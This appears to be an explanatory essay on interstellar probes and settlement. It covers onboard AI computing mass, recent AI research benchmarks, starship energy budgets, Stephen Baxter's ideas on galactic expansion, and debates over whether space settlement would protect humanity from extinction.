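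The computer would use about 100 megawatts. Solar cells that deliver a kilowatt per kilogram would add 100 tonnes. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which a probe in empty space can lose only by radiating it away, so radiators at a kilowatt per kilogram would add another 100 tonnes. Other systems, at half the mass of the 40-tonne computer, would add 20. The part of the ship that reaches the target would therefore total 260 tonnes. At Sannah's speed, every tonne that stops needs about four tonnes of braking fuel, so the ship would need more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel to stop this payload.

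Some of these inputs are generous. Hein and Baxter note that spacecraft computers perform about a hundred times worse per kilogram than those on the ground, yet MareNostrum is a ground computer. If that gap remained, the computer would have a mass of 4,000 tonnes. They also write that most missions don't need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, so giving a Philosopher enough computing power for an entire brain is odd.

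The AI in this design is switched off between the stars, where there is no sunlight to power it. Sannah III, who takes calls throughout her voyage, would need another source of power. A tonne or two of fusion fuel holds enough energy to supply 100 megawatts for 80 years, but the reactor would have to run the whole time. Switching the AI off may prevent some radiation damage, although cosmic rays could still destroy circuits. A simpler computer would have to steer the ship, deal with faults and turn the AI back on at arrival.

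### The estimate in late 2026

In 2018, Hein and Baxter took mid-century as the typical forecast for AGI. Some of a Philosopher's abilities have arrived much sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Across eight tasks, the best human expert used 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

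Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model its research problem, and its experiments were done in software. A probe's situation is closer to laboratory biology, where experiments take weeks and use up material. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and compared the agents' choices with what the laboratory had done. The two best agents, one of them running Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. None of the five met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first. Reilly and colleagues retried five of the failed decisions with GPT-6 Astra, and a one-sentence hint corrected all of them. The model therefore had the knowledge it needed, but a probe at Alpha Centauri would have nobody to give it the hint. The researchers' company sells this kind of test data, so it has an interest in showing a gap in the agents'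 abilities.

A Philosopher also has to find its own questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had models propose studies of American politics and compared the proposals with published work by the political scientist Jim Snyder. Graders usually preferred the newest models' designs to Snyder's but found their questions less valuable. The human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were good, so the result may reflect the lack of a clear standard as much as a weakness in the models.

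The hardware has also improved faster than the paper assumed, at least in power use. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which performs 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, precise enough for most AI work. That already exceeds the paper's target for 2050 on the same power, though on the 64-bit numbers of traditional supercomputing the data centre reaches only about 1.3 × 10^18. Mass is further from the target. The chips fill about 556 racks, and if a rack weighs one to two tonnes, a computer performing 10^20 operations a second would weigh 350 to 700 tonnes, compared with the paper's 40.

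The required computing power is the least certain number. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second could match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. At Hein and Baxter's computing density for 2050, 10^15 operations a second would need a 400-gram computer. Simulating the brain in detail takes far more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates, which run from 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' chemistry. So 10^20 is a reasonable guess for copying a brain, though a mission only needs to match the brain's abilities.

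A single Rubin rack, which NVIDIA sells for running models with trillions of parameters, performs about 2.9 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its share of the 100 megawatts is 180 kilowatts. With the paper's ratios for solar cells, radiators and other systems, the package would weigh roughly 2 to 3.5 tonnes. Shielding and spare parts could multiply that several times, and nobody has shown that a model can run a mission alone for decades. Even so, the package might no longer be the heaviest thing on board, since Crawford wanted 200 tonnes for probes, instruments and their support.

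A smaller computer wouldn't reduce the weight of a Founder's mining and building equipment or solve the problem of raising a child without parents. But a probe could launch before AGI exists. Hein and Baxter suggest transmitting a newer AI to a probe already in flight, much as engineers update spacecraft software today. On an 80-year flight, the AI in use on arrival at Alpha Centauri could be more than 70 years newer than the ship, provided the old hardware could run it.

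## Expansion through the galaxy and the survival of humanity

In *Three Roads to the Stars*, another of his 2010 papers for Project Icarus, Baxter asks how soon an interstellar probe could be built and launched, and what kind of society would do it. The date matters because Icarus assumed straightforward extensions of present technology. That assumption is less likely to hold the later the launch, and many earlier studies had put the first launch centuries away.

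Baxter's three scenarios differ in how fast a civilisation's energy use grows and whether the civilisation stays on Earth or spreads to other planets. He concludes that an Earth-bound culture whose energy use grows no faster than today's might build a probe of minimum mass on a timescale shorter than centuries. With high but physically possible growth, it might launch a Daedalus-class ship about as soon. The third scenario presumably involves an interplanetary society, though the abstract gives no separate result for one. Baxter adds that people would have to break with past technological and cultural patterns.

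Energy is a sensible yardstick because a starship needs so much of it. A moving mass carries an energy of ½mv², so the 450-tonne Daedalus payload at 0.12c carries about 2.9 × 10^20 joules. That is about half of the roughly 6 × 10^20 joules the world uses in a year. The whole launch takes far more, because a rocket puts most of its energy into the exhaust. Firing 50,000 tonnes of fuel backwards at 10,000 km a second takes 2.5 × 10^21 joules, or about four years of world energy use. The fusion fuel would supply that energy, but only a very rich civilisation could gather the fuel and build the ship.

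If people would accept a launch that used at most 1% of the world's annual energy, world energy use would first have to grow about 400-fold. That would take about 320 years at 1.9% a year, 200 years at 3% and 125 years at 5%. A one-tonne payload would already meet the limit if engineers could shrink the engine in proportion, which is doubtful. So Baxter's conclusions look reasonable, but the date depends heavily on the growth rate and on how small a useful probe can be.

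Marc Millis, who once ran NASA's research on advanced propulsion, reached a much later date in the same volume of JBIS. Centauri Dreams reports his estimate that a probe able to stop at Alpha Centauri would have to wait until about 2463, if energy use grows by 1.9% a year and spaceflight's tiny share of it stays the same. By then the world would be using about 5,000 times as much energy as in 2010. The waste heat would equal roughly half the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which means that much of the industry would have to be off the planet. Millis warned that the results vary dramatically with the assumptions.

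### A galaxy in a million years

Baxter looked much further ahead in "A Human Galaxy", a 2005 JBIS paper. Voyager 1 would need 73,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, but he thinks ships could one day travel at a tenth of the speed of light. According to Centauri Dreams, he expects settlement to spread at about half that speed and to fill the galaxy in perhaps a million years. He assumes that nobody finds a way to travel faster than light and that no intelligent aliens are in the way.

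The calculation comes from the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who used it in 1975 to argue that aliens, if they existed, should have reached the Earth by now. He estimated that ships at 0.1c could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years without pausing, and that pauses as long as the voyages would double the time. At that speed, a ship takes a century to travel ten light-years. If the new colony needs another century before it can send out ships of its own, the frontier moves ten light-years every 200 years, an average speed of 0.05c.

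Even if settlers paused for a thousand years at each stop, they would reach the far side of the galaxy in about eight million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion. It is less certain that colonies would keep founding new ones. If each colony founds two more and only 40% of them survive, every generation of colonies is smaller than the last, and the expansion eventually dies out. People at the frontier therefore need a reason to keep expanding, and most of Baxter's paper is about what that reason could be.

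### Plans, dreams and genes

Baxter thinks the motive for expansion changes with the timescale. Over a few centuries, people can follow conscious plans, and he gives the British Empire and the founding of the United States as examples. A 100-year mission to Alpha Centauri falls in this range. He admits that the people who began such projects didn't fully define them, but he sees a continuity of vision, values and purpose.

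The British Empire is a weak parallel for a starship. Traders, settlers and governments built it piecemeal, and most of them hoped for a return in their own lifetimes. A merchant ship could return from India with its cargo within a couple of years. A starship would send back only data, and only after decades, so each generation of backers would need another reason to keep paying. In Baxter's own "StarCall", people abandon the follow-up missions within a lifetime. Paul Gilster, who reported on the 2005 paper, was less optimistic than Baxter and thought that a century-long project would require a drastic change in society's priorities.

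In a thousand years, a frontier moving at 0.05c would reach 50 light-years from the Sun. That region holds about 2,000 stars, if stars are as common there as in Crawford's sample. No plan lasts that long, so Baxter turns to shared "dreams", the ideas a people has of itself below the level of conscious thought. He credits such an idea with helping Rome dominate the West for a thousand years, and writes that "perhaps we will build starships as we build cathedrals".

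Rome supports only part of this. The idea of Rome outlasted every emperor's plans, and the eastern empire still called itself Roman until 1453. But the empire reached its greatest extent early in the second century, so for most of that time the idea held people together without making them expand. Romans could also get a letter to Britain in weeks, whereas settlements 50 light-years apart would wait a century for each reply. Religions may be a better model than an empire, because they have kept scattered communities loosely united over long periods. Baxter's examples are also all successes, though many peoples with an equally grand idea of themselves didn't last.

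Baxter thinks it no longer makes sense to speak of purpose on the longest timescale. Humans might spread as other species move into new niches, and maintain their starships as unthinkingly as a bower bird builds her nest. This is plausible in one respect. Only people who leave can found colonies, so if the urge to leave is partly inherited, it should grow stronger at the frontier. But a bird needs only some twigs and a few days' work to build a nest, and no instinct could supply the energy for a starship.

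Baxter's most practical suggestion is that a few refugees from each crowded system would be enough to keep the expansion going. He notes that the most significant settlers of North America tended to come for ideological reasons. The difficulty is the energy needed to carry them. Ashworth (2016), in *Interstellar Travel and Straw Men*, estimates that an ark for a thousand people, travelling at 2% of the speed of light and braking at the far end, would need about 10^23 joules, or 10^20 joules per passenger. That is a sixth of the energy the world now uses in a year. Refugees could leave for the stars only if starships were already common, just as the Pilgrims could hire the *Mayflower* because merchants already had ships.

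By then the travellers may not be human in the present sense. A million years is several times the age of our species, and in his paper Baxter refers to "much-transformed" descendants. In an interview with the critical journal Vector (2011), he says evolutionary time is far longer than the life of any human institution, even the Catholic Church.

### Who says that expansion would save us?

According to Centauri Dreams, "A Human Galaxy" explains why people might spread through the galaxy, but doesn't rely on the claim that this would protect them. Stephen Hawking makes that claim in his *Starship Century* essay "Our Only Chance", which West summarises as saying that humanity can survive in the long term only by expanding into space.

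Hawking had said similar things before. Sawyer (2006), in *Colonizing Space*, quotes a speech in which Hawking lists sudden global warming, nuclear war, an engineered virus and "other dangers we have not yet thought of". SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with ensuring humanity's survival with space colonies* (2015) quotes his description of colonies as "life insurance", and objects that they are a long way from ensuring anyone's survival. Hawking makes a modest claim, that settlements elsewhere would reduce the risk, and a much stronger one, that humanity cannot survive without them.

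Baxter comes closest to making the modest claim in *Stephen Baxter* (2016), a Lightspeed interview about *The Medusa Chronicles*, his novel with Alastair Reynolds. In the book, an asteroid threatens the Earth in the 1960s and frightens governments into paying for a large space programme. Baxter imagines "safety caches of humans scattered around the system", so that no single event could destroy us. He means the Solar System, and he immediately turns to the adventure of exploring the Moon and Mars.

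In a 1999 interview in *About the Author*, on his official website, Stephen Baxter puts survival before expansion. He worries about population, food and water, and says that "the next century is probably the bottleneck". If people get through it and start to reach other worlds, he sees no limit. He described his non-fiction book *Deep Future* (2001) to *Vector* as "a sweep through possible future histories", which doesn't commit him to any one of them.

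Baxter's novels are poor evidence for what he believes, although several might seem to make Hawking's case. In *Flood* (2008) the sea covers all the land, and in *Ark* (2009) a starship carries off a few survivors. But Baxter told *Vector* that he thought of the ship first. He had been reading about experiments that shut volunteers in a mock spacecraft, and watching *Big Brother*, and he imagined ambitious young cadets stuck in a tank together. He added the flood to give them a reason to travel. He also said he hoped none of his books were "-ist" books.

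*Proxima* (2013) makes settlement look worse. Letson (2014), in *Russell Letson reviews Stephen Baxter*, describes the novel's interstellar pioneering as set against political madness at home. The United Nations ships unwilling colonists to a planet of Proxima Centauri to populate it before China can, and they soon start killing one another. Prisco, in *Take a wild trip to our nearest stellar neighbor in Proxima*, points out that the Solar System's coming war could also reach the new world through a gateway between the two systems. In the Xeelee Sequence, humans conquer the centre of the galaxy but are defeated and imprisoned after about a million years, according to the timeline in *The Works of Stephen Baxter* on his official website.

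Baxter called climate change "surely our greatest near-future threat". When he wrote about it in *Transcendent* (2005), he imagined a 2047 in which people had given up oil and were coping on Earth instead of leaving.

### What the insurance would cover

A simple model shows what extra settlements can and can't do. Suppose that each of N settlements has a probability p of being lost over some period, independently of the others. A common-cause risk, with probability q, destroys them all together. The chance of losing everything is then

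q + (1 − q)p^N

With invented values of 10% for p and 1% for q, the results are:

| Settlements | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |

The second settlement removes most of the danger. With three settlements, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from q, so another thousand would hardly reduce it, but halving q would cut the total risk to 0.6%. N counts only settlements that can survive without the Earth. A Martian base that needs spare parts from the Earth is excluded because it would fail soon after the Earth did.

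The case for going to other stars, and not just to Mars, is therefore mostly about q. A commenter on Centauri Dreams pointed out that an interstellar mission for survival makes sense only against a threat that would also reach the Moon and Mars. Distance helps against some of these threats. A passenger who boarded a starship with an engineered virus would probably fall ill decades before arrival, and a war would take decades to spread from star to star. Distance helps less against a hostile machine that can copy itself, which could travel as fast as the settlers.

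Even a small common-cause risk, q, adds up over long periods. If q is 1% a century, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, however many settlements it has. Filling the galaxy takes about a hundred times as long, so q would have to fall far below 1% for humanity to be likely to survive that long.

The Sun is slowly brightening, a danger that is certain to reach the whole Solar System. Baxter writes on his website that in a billion years or so the Earth's natural controls on its temperature will be near their limits. This is a reason to leave eventually, but if the galaxy takes a million years to fill, people could wait 900 million years before starting.

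For a faster disaster, the last resort would be a seedship. West reports that Freeman Dyson's essay in the anthology considers a similar idea, arks of human DNA, as perhaps the only way to reach deep space. A seedship would save nobody who was alive when it left. If it had one chance in ten of raising a healthy first generation, it would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth at most. It makes most sense when time is short and no independent settlement exists, but that is also when machines that can bring up children are least likely to be ready.

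### Could expansion make things worse?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion would increase the danger of extinction. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Independent worlds would have no government above them to keep the peace, and their people might in time become different species with little sympathy for one another. He favours giving up settlement and using space to protect the Earth.

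His worry about weapons is easy to understand given how much energy a starship carries. At full speed, the Daedalus payload has as much energy as 70,000 megatons of TNT, many times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

In the model, Deudney's argument is that q rises with N. Going from one settlement to three would still reduce the total risk unless it raised q from 1% to nearly 11%, but going from two to three would increase the total risk if it raised q to just 1.9%. His argument is therefore stronger against continued expansion than against the first independent settlement. Supporters can also reply that distance would protect settlements around different stars from one another, but that wouldn't help during the centuries before then, when all the settlements would be in the Solar System and within range of the same weapons.

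Kim Stanley Robinson doubts that the settlements would survive. In his novel *Aurora* (2015), a ship carries about 2,000 people to Tau Ceti. Its sealed ecosystem deteriorates, something on the target moon kills the settlers, and some of the crew struggle home. Robinson (2016) makes the same argument in nonfiction in *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?* An ark has to be big enough for a working ecosystem and small enough to accelerate, and perhaps no size meets both requirements. The crew's descendants would never have agreed to go. On arrival, a living planet might poison them, while a dead one would take centuries to make habitable, and the ark would have to keep working all that time.

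In one of the replies, *A Science Critique of Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson*, Baxter, James Benford and Miller (2015) accept that nobody knows how to keep a closed ecosystem going for long, and say this may be a harder problem than propulsion. They think the crew is probably large enough to found a population, but note that the ship's wildernesses cover about half a square kilometre each, whereas a wolf pack may need 35 square kilometres. They also find it implausible that a moon with no other life would harbour an organism so well matched to human proteins. They are less concerned about dead worlds, because a galaxy billions of years old leaves plenty of time to transform such worlds.

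Baxter and his colleagues' figures for the ship support Robinson's case as much as they weaken it. They estimate its mass at 74 million tonnes. Launching it would take lasers of about 100,000 terawatts, about 5,000 times the power humanity uses, and stopping it would take 22.5 million tonnes of helium-3, more than 20 times the Moon's whole stock. They conclude that the novel doesn't prove human starflight impossible, though it illustrates the "tremendous difficulty" very well, and they don't argue that anyone needs to attempt it.

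Gregory Benford (2015), in *Envisioning Starflight Failing*, complains that Robinson rigs the story with a badly chosen moon and a run of convenient accidents. He answers the objection about consent by pointing out that emigrants have rarely asked their descendants. But an emigrant's child could usually move on or go back, and a child born halfway to Tau Ceti could do neither. Benford also thinks the argument for spreading out to avoid extinction is too narrow. He sees expansion as part of human evolution, which is close to Baxter's genetic motive.

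Ashworth's reply is more useful because it changes the plan. He expects people to live in thousands of space colonies around the Sun before anyone builds an ark. That would give them centuries to learn how to run closed ecosystems. At their destination they would need only asteroids or small moons for raw material, so they could ignore the poisonous planets and the dead ones. A Solar System economy could also be up to a million times larger than today's, enough to pay for the ark.

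That plan still depends on life support that doesn't exist. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) discusses an essay by the Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, who notes that a person in an industrialised country typically depends on 3 to 10 hectares of land. The International Space Station has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747. Robinson's fictional ship has 96 square kilometres for about 2,100 people, or 4.6 hectares each, which is within Wordsworth's range. Wordsworth hopes to extend the whole biosphere into space, starting with enclosed habitats on the Moon, Mars or asteroids. One reader of the article replied that machines explore more cheaply, and asked why human survival should depend on crews.

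Millis argues in response that engineers working on starflight would have to develop closed life support sooner than those building Moon or Mars bases, which can still depend on the Earth. He adds that the same systems could keep people alive here after a disaster, so the benefit would begin long before any launch. But a government that wanted shelters on the Earth could build them without designing a starship.

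Despite their differences, Ashworth and Robinson agree that preparing for a voyage will take centuries and require a sustainable civilisation on Earth. This is a problem for anyone who wants starships as insurance against extinction. If the risk of human extinction were 10% per century and independent settlements were 300 years away, the chance of extinction before they were ready would be 27%. Only work on reducing the dangers, or on building shelters on Earth, could lower that chance.
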